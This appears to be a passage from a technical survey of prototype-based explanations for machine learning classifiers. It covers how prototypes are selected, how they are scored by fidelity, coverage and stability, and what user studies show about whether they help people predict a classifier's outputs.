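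| Dataset | Euclidean distance | Original proximity | GAP proximity | The forest itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Blood alcohol | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| German credit | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Investment funds | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.55 | – |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.78 | – |

Using the forest instead of Euclidean distance made a large difference, but refining the forest proximity barely changed the scores. Yampolsky and colleagues also tried a method that looks for dense regions, and the forest measures again did better than Euclidean distance on every dataset except the handwritten digits, where all four scores were between 0.986 and 0.989. Some of the advantage on the other datasets may come from the units of the features, which affect Euclidean distance but not the trees.

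These scores measure how well the nearest-prototype rule matches the true labels rather than the forest's predictions. They show that the forest supplies a useful distance, but not that the prototypes explain the forest.

A good distance measure can also make the list of prototypes too short to be informative. With GAP proximity, one 4 and one 9 were enough for an F1 score of 0.997. A person who saw those two images would not learn that some people close the top of a 4 and others leave it open.

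### Classifiers that compare whole examples

When a classifier decides by comparing inputs with prototypes, the prototypes cannot be independent of the model. Each prototype is a whole example in some of these classifiers and part of one in others.

The Bayesian Case Model, which Poché and colleagues describe, uses whole examples as prototypes. It divides the data into clusters, identifies the features that characterize each cluster, and chooses the example that best matches those features as the prototype. The model then calculates the probability that a new input belongs to each cluster, and a simple classifier can use these probabilities to predict the class. A person sees the prototype of the most likely cluster. This prototype explains why the model assigned the input to that cluster, but not how the classifier turned the probabilities into a class.

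The network of Angelov and Soares also uses whole images, each represented by 4,096 numbers from a network trained on ImageNet. It processes the images of a class one at a time. An image becomes a new prototype if its density is at least that of the densest existing prototype or at most that of the least dense. Since an image's density depends only on its distance to the mean, this rule selects extreme images as well as central ones. If the members of class A arrive in increasing order, all seven become prototypes.

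The nearest prototype absorbs any other image and moves towards it. After the first such move, the prototype no longer exactly matches a real image. The method also creates artificial examples around the prototypes of small classes until all classes have the same number of prototypes. The moved and artificial prototypes are not a subset of the training data, although Angelov and Soares describe prototypes as a small, highly representative subset of it.

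PivotTree, the method of Cascione and colleagues, builds a decision tree that splits on an input's similarity to chosen real training examples, called pivots. On the iris data, one such tree labels a flower versicolor if its similarity to the first pivot is above 0.89. If not, it labels the flower virginica if its similarity to the second pivot is above 0.85, and otherwise setosa. In a variant, the splits depend on which of two pivots the input is closer to. For images, people may find this easier to follow than a numerical threshold.

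At each step, the algorithm looks for two kinds of pivots in each class. Discriminative pivots are the examples whose similarity to the others best separates the classes. Descriptive pivots, which are roughly medoids, have the greatest total similarity to the other members of their class at that point in the tree. The algorithm then splits on whichever candidates divide the data best.

One rule is enough to classify all twelve points in the dataset correctly. Inputs within a distance of 3 of the example at 8 are class B, and all others are class A. This rule explains the classifier completely, but it includes no example from class A. It would also put an input at 1,000 in class A. A complete explanation of a classifier therefore doesn't necessarily give an overview of the data.

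Cascione and colleagues tested PivotTree on 45 datasets of tables, images, time series and text. The basic tree used nine pivots on average and had a mean F1 score of 0.71, against 0.72 for an ordinary decision tree. On images it scored 0.69, while a nearest-neighbour classifier that used the same embeddings and all the training data scored 0.94.

Pivots worked less well as a plain list of prototypes. With at most 20 prototypes, the nearest-neighbour rule had a mean F1 score of 0.67 with pivots, 0.70 with k-medoids and 0.76 with Bien and Tibshirani's covering method. Covering used more prototypes, 19 on average compared with 12 pivots. The paper's better nearest-neighbour results for pivots, up to 0.79, come from a version that keeps the entire training set and uses the pivots only to describe each example. A person could read the list of pivots, but that version's predictions depend on thousands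 of other examples.

### ProtoPNet and parts of images

ProtoPNet, a neural network from 2019, uses parts of images as prototypes because a whole image of a bird does not show which part matters. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) trained it on 5,994 photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species.

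The network converts a photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 positions, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. A prototype is a list of 128 numbers too. For each prototype, the network finds the grid position with the smallest squared distance d and turns it into a similarity score:

$$g = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon}.$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The score is large when d is near zero and falls towards zero as d grows. The network multiplies the scores by learned weights, adds them up for each species, and predicts the species with the highest total.

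Training adjusts the prototypes freely, so at first they don't correspond to any image. The projection step then replaces each prototype with the closest embedding of a patch from a training photograph. After that, a person can look at the exact patch whose embedding the network uses, rather than a similar one. Different prototypes can end up on the same patch. Among the 9,000 pairs of prototypes from the same species, Nauta and colleagues found 63 in which the two prototypes were identical.

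Even after projection, the visible patch may leave out pixels that affect the prototype. Each layer of a deep network combines information from neighbouring positions, so the embedding at one grid position can depend on pixels well outside the corresponding square. Training also favours parts that distinguish a species from others, which may not be the most typical parts of the bird.

ProtoTree places such patches in a decision tree, where the similarity between an image and the patch at each step determines the path. A person has fewer comparisons to follow than in a sum over hundreds of scores.

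| Classifier | What a prototype is | Real training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Case Model | whole example | yes |
| Angelov and Soares's network | whole image | at first, but it can move |
| PivotTree | whole example | yes |
| ProtoPNet and ProtoTree | part of an image | yes, after projection |

### Prototypes in pretrained models

Recent work often starts from a large pretrained network and leaves its weights fixed. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, did this for images of the digestive tract. Their network divides each image into 196 patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers. They clustered the patches of each class and kept 5 to 15 prototypes for each. Their rules describe similarity to these prototypes with terms such as "high" or "low", and a person can look at the real patch nearest to each prototype.

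This approach was within a few percentage points of conventional classifiers using the same embeddings when the network was pretrained on five million images from the same field of medicine. Its AUC on one dataset was about 0.99. It fell further behind when the network had been trained on ordinary photographs. The aim was to find out what the pretrained network had already learned, so the prototypes describe the network's embeddings as well as the classifier that uses them.

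A prototype of "abnormal" might show only healthy tissue because of how the patches were labelled. In the two classification tasks, doctors had labelled whole images, and Vasilakakis and Iakovidis gave every patch the label of its image, so healthy tissue in an abnormal image counts as abnormal. They acknowledge this possible bias. They could avoid it in a third task, outlining polyps, because they had labels for individual pixels.

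*Tell me why* (2025) also uses patches and a fixed pretrained network, but it learns the prototypes during training. It measures how strongly each prototype is present in an image by averaging the highest similarity scores among the patches. A final layer adds up these values using only positive weights, so a prototype can only count in favour of a class. This makes the sum easier to follow.

Pretrained networks still need several prototypes per class. *Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in X-ray Tomography* (2026) describes a network for finding flaws in aerospace materials. Experts chose six patches for each type of prototype, and training started from the average of the patches' embeddings. A design with only two prototypes did not fit the data. Adding a prototype for sound material at the edge of an air gap kept the network from mistaking these high-contrast edges for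 defects.

An analyst explaining a text classifier might choose prototypes using embeddings from a general language model, because these are readily available. Cascione and colleagues did this for six text datasets, which was appropriate because their tree makes its decisions with the same embeddings. If the classifier is a different model, replacing it leaves the prototypes unchanged, so they fail the randomization test, just as prototypes from raw inputs do.

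### Similar for different reasons

Even if a classifier decides by similarity, a person may misunderstand what makes two images similar to the classifier. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the colour matters while the model uses the shape.

Nauta and colleagues looked for such cases in ProtoPNet. They changed the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of the photographs and measured how much each prototype's similarity score fell. If changing the hue hardly affects the score, hue is unimportant to that prototype. They adjusted the strength of the changes so that all five moved the embeddings by the same average distance.

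One prototype showed red webbed feet. Its score depended mostly on hue, although a person might expect it to represent the webbing, and the most similar test images from other species showed red feet without webs. Hue mattered little for another prototype, which showed a red eye. Its closest matches included birds with black eyes surrounded by light and dark stripes. A third prototype showed a patch of green plumage from a spotted catbird, and the network matched it with plumage of another colour that had a similar dotted pattern.

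Other prototypes looked alike but depended on different visual features. Of four patches from white pelicans, one depended mainly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

Nauta and colleagues did not ask anyone what they saw in these patches, so their account of what people see is a guess. The examples of feet and eyes are still convincing because readers can look at the matching images themselves. It is unknown how many of the 2,000 prototypes are misleading in this way.

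Their statistical check is less convincing. They used a t-test to compare each prototype's importance scores on training and test images, and they take p-values below 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ as confirmation that the two sets do not differ, but p-values that small would normally indicate a clear difference. The alterations can also overlap, since smoothing an image's texture may blur its shapes.

### Boundaries, features and causes

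Prototypes do not show where the decision boundary runs, unless the classifier itself uses the nearest-prototype rule. In the twelve-point dataset, a person who saw 8 and 14 with their outputs might put the boundary halfway between them, at 11. The second classifier has it at 12, and a classifier with a boundary at 10.5 or 13.5 would give the same outputs on all twelve examples. No selection of training examples can distinguish these classifiers by their outputs. Counterfactuals are better suited to locating the boundary, because they show an example on the other side of it. But they can also mislead. Poché and colleagues point out that the line between two examples may cross a complicated boundary several times.

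Prototypes also don't show which features the classifier uses. Suppose that every member of class A is also red and every member of class B is blue. One classifier might use only the number and another only the colour. Both would label all twelve examples correctly, and a person looking at a red 2, a red 14 and a blue 8 could not tell which classifier produced the labels. To find out, someone has to change one feature while keeping the other, for example by running the classifiers on a blue 2.

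Kuchar does something similar for random forests with a measure called proximity importance. It replaces the value of one feature in an example with the value from another example, then calculates the share of trees in which the first example reaches a different terminal node. It uses only trees that classify the first example correctly and were not trained on it. For two films, it might show that they are similar mainly because both are animated adventures. Printing the most important features beside each prototype would make the list much more informative. However, the measure can underestimate the importance of two features that carry the same information, because changing only one of them may have little effect.

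A prototype may also have had no effect on a prediction. Suppose a learning algorithm puts the lower boundary halfway between the two closest examples of different classes, which are 4 and 6. Removing the prototype at 2 from the training data leaves the boundary at 5, so an input at 4.7 is still assigned to class A. Removing the example at 4 instead moves the boundary to 4.5, and the same input is assigned to class B.

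Finding influential examples takes a separate calculation. The direct way is to retrain the model without each example in turn. This is too slow for large models, so influence functions use the trained model's gradients to estimate the effect of removing each example. Poché and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how well these estimates work for deep networks. One group found the estimates fragile because deep networks violate the method's mathematical assumptions. Another replied that the estimates measure something slightly different from the effect of retraining and are still useful for explanation.

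## How can a set of prototypes be tested without asking people?

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually score a list of prototypes with formulas. Common formulas measure how well the list classifies new inputs, how closely it reproduces the classifier's outputs, how well it covers the data, and how much it changes when the data change. These scores often conflict, even in the twelve-point dataset.

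### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is the share of examples that the nearest-prototype classifier ĉ labels correctly. Fidelity is the share to which it gives the same label as f, the classifier being explained:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,[\,\hat{c}(x_i) = f(x_i)\,].$$

Both should use examples held out from training, but the twelve points are enough to show how the measures differ. Let f be the earlier classifier, which has a single boundary at 5 and misclassifies 14 and 15.

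| Prototypes | Accuracy | Fidelity | Coverage (radius 2.5) | Compactness | MMD² for class A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (A), 8 (B) | 83% | 100% | 83% | 3.08 | 0.463 |
| 2, 14 (A), 8 (B) | 100% | 83% | 100% | 1.08 | 0.153 |
| 4, 14 (A), 6, 10 (B) | 100% | 83% | 83% | 1.25 | 0.296 |
| all twelve | 100% | 83% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Compactness is the average distance from an example to the nearest prototype of its own class. Lower is better for both compactness and MMD², which is computed here with the triangular kernel of width 3.

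The shortest list has the lowest accuracy and the highest fidelity because it makes the same two mistakes as f. Fidelity is the better measure for explaining a classifier, since an explanation should also reproduce the classifier's mistakes. If the labels are the classifier's outputs, 14 counts as class B, and the second list also agrees with f on all twelve examples.

High accuracy doesn't show that prototypes are typical. The third list consists of examples at the edges of their clusters and still classifies everything correctly. A list can also be accurate because it is long, as with the 3,372 prototypes for the postal digits, so accuracy means little without the number of prototypes.

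In *Alike Parts*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) measured fidelity to random forests on six datasets. Greedy k-medoids with the same number of prototypes in every class matched or beat the adaptive algorithm of Tan, Soloviev, Hooker and Wells on all six. On a dataset of apples, k-medoids scored 0.93, the adaptive algorithm scored 0.79, and a single decision tree trained to imitate the forest scored 0.83. These results may not be evidence against adaptive allocation, because k-medoids may have used more prototypes, and the results table doesn't give the number each method used. The scores are also optimistic, because they are the best that each method reached on the test data after tuning.

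### Coverage, compactness and discrepancy

Coverage depends on the radius. The prototypes 2, 14 and 8 cover 67% of the examples at a radius of 1.5 and all of them at 2.5. At a radius of 14, prototypes 2 and 8 alone cover every example. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) notes that a prototype represents a small neighbourhood more faithfully, but a large neighbourhood makes the explanation more general. Plotting coverage against the radius is more informative than reporting coverage at a single radius.

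Compactness doesn't require a radius, but it depends on the units and improves whenever a prototype is added. It also favours methods that minimize the same distance. Yampolsky and colleagues therefore propose calculating such measures with both Euclidean distance and the forest's GAP proximity, and calling a method better only if it scores better with both.

A low MMD doesn't guarantee that every cluster has a prototype, as the tie in class A between the pair 2 and 14 and the pair 1 and 4 showed.

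### Scores for each cluster

All of these measures average over examples, so a small cluster hardly affects them. If a class has 1,000 members and 20 of them form a separate cluster, a set of prototypes that omits the cluster can still cover 98% of the class. Reporting the coverage of each cluster, or at least the lowest of these figures, would reveal the omission.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, include a measure of this kind in ProtoScore, a set of nine automatic scores for networks with built-in prototypes. They divide the embeddings of each class into clusters with k-means. A cluster C with centre μ counts as represented if some prototype p satisfies

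$$\lVert p-\mu\rVert < \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{z\in C}\lVert z-\mu\rVert,$$

that is, if p is closer to the centre than the average member is. The score is the share of clusters that are represented.

Monke and colleagues tested two kinds of network on recordings of heartbeats, with four prototypes per network. Three of the networks gave every recording the same label as its prototype, so they scored a perfect 1.00 for what ProtoScore calls correctness. The same three scored 0.00 for represented clusters, because their prototypes lay too far from every cluster's centre. These prototypes were points learned during training, so they didn't have to be real recordings. ProtoScore also averages its nine scores into a total, which was between 0.56 and 0.59 for these networks. The researchers warn that a total can hide weaknesses like the 0.00 for represented clusters.

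The cluster score also has problems. In a two-member cluster, each member's distance from the centre equals the average distance, so neither 14 nor 15 could represent the far pair in class A. The procedure tries only 2 to 15 clusters per class, so it would split class B, which has just one cluster.

### Stability under resampling

If a slightly different sample gives a very different list, it is hard to argue that the prototypes describe the data. The usual test selects prototypes from several overlapping samples and compares the resulting lists by their Jaccard index, the number of examples on both lists divided by the number on either:

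$$J(S_1,S_2) = \frac{|S_1\cap S_2|}{|S_1\cup S_2|}.$$

The Jaccard index is too strict when examples are nearly interchangeable. The lists 2, 8, 14 and 2, 8, 15 give the same overview, but their index is only 0.5. A method that always returned 2 and 8 would score a perfect 1, even though it would miss the far pair, 14 and 15.

One remedy is to measure how far the prototypes move. ProtoScore does this with exp(−average distance), which gives 0.72 for the two longer lists, since one prototype in three moves by 1. However, the score depends on the units, and would drop to 0.04 if all the values were ten times larger. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020), which is about selecting features rather than examples, describes measures that give a higher score when two lists contain similar items.

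Long lists also overlap more by chance. *Regularized Greedy Column Subset Selection* (2018) therefore reports the average Jaccard index next to the value expected for random selections. For two random lists of m examples from the same n, the expected value is roughly

$$\frac{m/n}{2-m/n},$$

which is 0.04 if the lists contain 8% of the data and 0.13 if they contain 23%.

### Prototypes from topological data analysis

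Eckert and colleagues compared nine methods on 15 datasets. Two of the methods were new and based on persistent homology. This technique connects all pairs of examples within a certain distance of each other and gradually increases that distance, so that separate groups merge, and loops form and fill in. It records the distance at which each group or loop appears and disappears. One new method, TPS, uses this record to select examples that take part in merges of a chosen scale, first among the members of a class and their nearest non-members, then among the members that remain. The other, BoundaryTPS, concentrates on examples near other classes.

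They divided each dataset into ten parts and selected prototypes ten times, leaving out a different part each time. The table shows the averages over the datasets. The G-mean is the geometric mean of the shares of each class that a classifier gets right, so it is zero if the classifier gets every example of some class wrong. The last column ranks how well the prototypes preserve the loops in the training data, where 1 is the best possible rank.

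| Method | Examples kept | Jaccard index | Expected by chance | G-mean (nearest neighbour) | Average rank for loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPS | 23% | **0.225** | 0.11 | 0.79 | 3.6 |
| BoundaryTPS | 18% | 0.202 | 0.09 | 0.76 | **2.0** |
| Hart's condensing | 23% | 0.170 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 3.2 |
| ICF | 13% | 0.157 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 7.1 |
| IB3 | 20% | 0.134 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| DROP3 | 11% | 0.080 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 5.6 |
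| SPOT | 8% | 0.076 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 7.0 |
| Condensing and editing | 8% | 0.057 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 5.4 |
| K-means (averages) | 8% | – | – | **0.86** | 6.9 |

ICF, IB3 and DROP3 are older data-reduction methods. The chance column is a rough estimate from the average list sizes. Any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their examples, so two lists that each contain a random fraction f of their training set would have a Jaccard index of about 4f/(9 − 4f).

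Eckert and colleagues say their methods are stable because they select examples by the overall structure of a class, whereas methods such as DROP3 chain together many local decisions. List size probably explains part of the stability. The five methods with the highest Jaccard index are also the five that keep the most examples, and the four that best preserve loops are the four that keep the most. TPS and SPOT both overlap about twice as much as expected by chance. TPS is still ahead, 0.13 to 0.04, if one subtracts chance and rescales with (J − chance)/(1 − chance), where J is the Jaccard index.

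The experiment also retuned each method for every training set. If SPOT chose 10 prototypes per class for one training set and 50 for another, the Jaccard index could be at most 0.2, even if the longer list contained the whole shorter one. A test of a method's stability by itself would have to fix the length of the list.

Stability under resampling is also different from robustness to wrong labels. On three simulated datasets, Eckert and colleagues gave 20% of the training examples a wrong label. DROP3 was one of the least stable methods under resampling, but its G-mean stayed at about 0.71. Wrong labels create false boundaries, which lowered the G-mean from 0.71 to 0.62 for TPS and from 0.57 to 0.36 for BoundaryTPS.

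### Do the rankings agree?

In the topological study, the methods' rankings by accuracy and by stability are practically unrelated. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones) is 0.05 for the eight methods that have both scores. The correlation between accuracy and loop preservation is −0.15. An analyst who cared most about accuracy would choose K-means or SPOT, and one who cared about preserving loops would choose BoundaryTPS.

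In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) trained a network on rotated handwritten digits and selected six prototypes per class with three methods. They measured non-representativeness, which is the network's average error on the prototypes, and diversity, which is based on the distances between the prototypes. The two measures ranked the methods in exactly opposite orders.

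| Method | Non-representativeness (lower is better) | Diversity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| K-medoids | **0.04** | 8.81 |
| MMD-critic | 0.30 | 9.59 |
| ProtoDash | 0.70 | **11.01** |

K-medoids chose 4s with thin strokes and open tops, which the network classified easily, while the other methods showed more of the variety among 4s. A low error isn't obviously better here. ProtoDash's prototypes suggested that the network might confuse 7s with 2s, which an engineer would want to know.

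In the random forest study, Yampolsky and colleagues compared k-medoids with a method that looks for dense regions. With GAP proximity, the method with better compactness had the worse F1 score on three of the four public datasets. The number of prototypes may have contributed to this result, since the researchers chose it separately for each method to maximize F1.

Methods also tend to score best on the measure they optimize. *ExplainReduce* (2025), which selects a few local explanations to stand for many, found that the variant designed for coverage had the best coverage and the variants designed to reduce error had the best fidelity. A fair comparison should therefore include at least one measure that none of the methods optimizes. It should also use prototype lists of equal length.

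### Computing cost

Many selection methods need the distance between every pair of examples. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a full table has 3.6 billion entries and takes 14.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. For a dataset of 581,011 examples, it would take 1.35 terabytes. Testing stability on ten samples means repeating the selection ten times.

Running k-medoids separately within each of ten equal classes reduces the number of entries to 360 million. This doesn't work for covering, which also needs the distances between classes.

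For larger datasets, de Mathelin, Cecchi and colleagues (2025), in *OneBatchPAM*, compared several approximations with FasterPAM, a fast version of partitioning around medoids that uses all the distances. These are the averages for five datasets of 4,176 to 19,999 examples:

| Approach | Time relative to FasterPAM | Increase in total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Choose medoids from small random samples | 3% | 13% |
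| Estimate each swap from new random batches | 1,670% | 2.8% |
| Compare all candidates using one random batch | 16% | 1.7% |
| Choose medoids at random | 0% | 63% |

Their single-batch method works well because it samples only the examples used to judge the candidates, so every example can still become a medoid. To choose 10 medoids from MNIST, the method uses a batch of about 1,330 images and calculates 80 million distances instead of 3.6 billion.

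De Mathelin and colleagues warn that the batch may contain no member of a small, distant group, which can leave that group without a medoid. In MNIST, a cluster of 20 images would have a 64% chance of being missed by the batch. One way to check for missed groups is to measure the distance from every example to its nearest prototype and look at the most distant examples. With 100 prototypes, this requires only 6 million distance calculations.

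### Compression or explanation?

One objection is that these measures test compression, meaning whether a short list can replace the full dataset in a calculation. A person doesn't classify images by adding up squared differences between pixels, so two lists with the same fidelity may differ greatly in how much a person learns from them. Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge that their evidence comes from such substitute measures and that only user studies can show whether their method improves understanding.

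A common reply is that a list which fails these tests can't explain well either, and for coverage of clusters this is convincing. If no prototype resembles an untreated collapsed lung, the list can't show anyone what one looks like. The reply is less convincing for accuracy and fidelity, because a person may succeed where the nearest-prototype rule fails. Someone who sees an upright 7 will usually recognize a slanted one, even if it is closer to a 1 in pixel distance. A low Jaccard index doesn't rule out a good explanation either, as the lists with 14 and 15 show.

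Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose using automatic measures to decide which few explanations are worth testing on people. It seems best to filter sets of prototypes first by how well they cover each cluster, and then to compare the fidelity of those short enough to read.

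## Do prototypes help people predict what a classifier will do?

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a classifier's outputs on new inputs. It tests an explanation directly, because someone who understands how a classifier behaves should be able to predict what it will do. Few experiments have tested simulatability, or something close to it, with typical examples. Most of them are small, and their results are mixed.

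### How researchers measure simulatability

*ConSim* (2025) divides a simulatability experiment into three phases. Participants first read a description of the task and see the global explanation, which could be a list of prototypes. They then study some inputs together with the classifier's outputs. Finally, they predict the classifier's outputs for new inputs, and their score is the share they predict correctly.

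Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call this kind of task forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input, the classifier's output for it and an explanation of that output, and then predict the output for an altered version of that input. Forward simulation suits a list of prototypes better, because the list is meant to be useful for any input.

In both tests, the right answer is the classifier's output, even if that output is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird recognition, therefore counts separately how often participants name the classifier's prediction and how often they name the true species.

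In the twelve-point dataset, the classifier with a single boundary at 5 wrongly puts 14 and 15 in class B. A person who ignores the explanation and gives every example its true label will predict this classifier's output correctly on ten of the twelve examples, or 83%. On a test made up of 14, 15 and two examples that the classifier gets right, the same person scores 50%. Hase and Bansal balance their tests in this way. Without such balance, a high score may mostly reflect what people already know about the classes.

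Because experiments with people are slow, *ConSim* also lets a language model replace the participant. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation, in which case their scores don't show whether it would help a person. All the results below come from experiments with people.

### A pilot study with four people

Kim and colleagues included a small pilot study in their 2016 paper on prototypes and criticisms. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and one new photograph. The participant had to say which group the new animal belonged to. Four men took part, and each of them worked with all four ways of presenting the groups:

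| What participants saw | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | **87.5%** | 20 | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41 | **1.04** |
| Random examples | 55% | 38 | 1.31 |
| All images (100 per species) | 56% | 33 | 1.86 |

Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The first three presentations used the same number of images, so participants who saw criticisms saw fewer prototypes. One participant said the criticisms made it easier to find the defining features of a group. Another comment was that searching for patterns in "a ton of images" was confusing.

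The study is too small to settle much, with four people each answering 18 questions that counted. If the questions were evenly divided, each person answered four or five per presentation, and the 12.5-percentage-point advantage of adding criticisms amounts to about two answers in the whole study. By a standard calculation, an experiment needs about 325 independent answers in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 75%. The gap between prototypes and random examples is larger and easier to believe, but it comes from equally few answers.

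The pilot also didn't test whether people understood a classifier. The right answer was the animal's true group, so participants had no classifier errors to predict. The pilot does suggest that a few well-chosen images can quickly teach people an unfamiliar category, which is useful when prototypes describe data.

### Prototypes compared with Shapley values

In a 2020 study by Tan, Soloviev, Hooker and Wells, people predicted the output of a tree ensemble better with prototypes than with Shapley values. Shapley values divide a prediction among the features, giving each a number for how far it raised or lowered the prediction.

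The result is evidence that prototypes can do better than lists of feature scores, a popular alternative, but a comparison of two explanations can't show that either is better than no explanation. Lists of feature scores may be easy to outperform. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw a clear display of feature importance were worse at noticing a model's errors than people who saw only a black box.

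### Before-and-after tests of five explanations

Hase and Bansal measured the effect of explanations by comparing results with and without them. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One dataset contained short film reviews, which a classifier labelled positive or negative. The other contained the kind of information about people that a census collects, from which a classifier predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

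In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They went back to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted outputs for altered inputs, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The change in accuracy from the first round to the second is the estimated effect of the explanation:

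| Explanation | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (weights for a few important features) | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that usually guarantees the output) | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Steps from the input to a different output | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |

These are percentage points, from an average starting accuracy of 70% in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test. Only the gain of 9.5 points for prototypes is statistically significant (p = 0.032). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 18 points. For the forward test, the interval runs from −12 to +7, so the data are compatible with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. (LIME also had a significant effect, of 11 points, when Hase and Bansal combined both tests for the income data.)

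The gain for prototypes is less certain than it looks. The table contains ten comparisons, and if no explanation had any effect, there would be about a 28% chance that at least one of ten independent comparisons had a p-value this low. Practice may also have helped, because participants answered the same questions twice. Accuracy in the counterfactual test also rose with each of the other four explanations, by an average of 5.2 points. The gain with prototypes was only about 4 points larger than that average, a difference well within the margin of error.

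For the prototype condition, Hase and Bansal built a separate network that gives an input the class of the most similar prototype. The nearest prototype was therefore part of how the network reached its decision, unlike prototypes that an analyst selects for some other classifier. The network had 40 prototypes per class for reviews and 20 per class for incomes. Participants saw only the prototype most similar to the input, the network's score and up to six features that contributed to the similarity.

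In one film review, the critic complained about the film but conceded that it had a funny moment or two, and the network classified the review as positive. The nearest prototype was another review in which the critic admitted a weakness and then, after a "but", found something acceptable. An altered version of the first review kept this structure, and the network still classified it as positive. With the prototype or LIME, five of six predictions were right, up from three of six. For a different review, the nearest prototype had no words marked as important, and Hase and Bansal could not clearly see why the network treated the two reviews as similar.

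Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input. In the forward test, participants could not look back at the examples while making predictions, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned. People who can keep a list of prototypes open while they work may do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. On the income data, prototypes received the lowest average rating of the five methods, 4.2 out of 7. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to answer correctly. Asking people whether they find prototypes helpful is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether prototypes help them predict the classifier's output.

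### Predicting and spotting a classifier's errors

People most need an explanation when the classifier is wrong. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested whether 631 participants could predict the choices of a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Each question showed a photograph and two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and asked which one the "robot" would choose. The network had misclassified two thirds of the photographs.

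Participants who saw no explanation predicted 85% of the network's correct decisions but only 33% of its errors. The likely cause is that people expect the network to see what they see themselves, which Yang, Vong and colleagues call belief projection. The more familiar the categories were, the better people predicted the correct decisions and the worse they predicted the errors.

Other participants also saw two training images from each category. Taken together, these groups did not predict the network's decisions significantly better than the groups without examples, whether the network was right or wrong. Some groups saw images that a computer model of the participant had picked as likely to lead people to the network's decision. These groups did better than groups that saw random images, but only when the network was right. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the network helped people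 predict its errors but made them slightly worse at predicting its correct decisions.

The images were whole training examples, but the method chose them separately for each photograph, so they were not prototypes of a class. A fixed list of prototypes is even less connected to a particular error, so there is little reason to expect it to do better at this task.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, report a more encouraging result. They showed 98 English speakers handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script the participants were unlikely to know. Alongside each digit, participants saw three training images from the class that the network had predicted, and they judged whether the prediction was correct. The network was wrong about half of the 36 digits.

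One group saw the nearest similar examples. The other saw typical examples, the training images closest to the class's median image in the regions that matter most to the network. The formula for ranking these images doesn't include the new digit, so if the method applies it to the whole class, as the paper describes, the group sees the same three images for every digit with the same predicted class. That makes the images prototypes in the ordinary sense.

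| | Typical examples | Nearest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong predictions (1–5, lower is better) | **2.49** | 2.83 |
| Rating of correct predictions (1–5, higher is better) | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Share of judgments that were right | **70%** | 65% |
| Seconds per digit | **12.9** | 15.7 |

Typical examples probably helped because they look less like a misread digit. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 4, the nearest 4s are likely to be odd ones that resemble the 2, which makes the error look reasonable. The mismatch is easier to see when the 2 is shown with ordinary 4s. The improvement was modest. Because every group saw examples, the study shows only that typical examples worked better than near ones. Participants also saw the network's answer and only had to judge it, which is easier than predicting it.

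The two studies are consistent if prototypes mainly help people who don't know the classes. An English speaker can't project their own beliefs about Kannada digits onto a network, so they have to rely on the examples. Yang, Vong and colleagues likewise found that examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories, though only for predicting the network's correct decisions.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) tested prototypes for a program that had learned to drive a simulated racing car. Twenty-five people saw one prototype for each of the program's actions, such as a scene in which it accelerates. Another 25 were told only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Both groups then looked at 20 new scenes and rated how likely the car was to drive safely.

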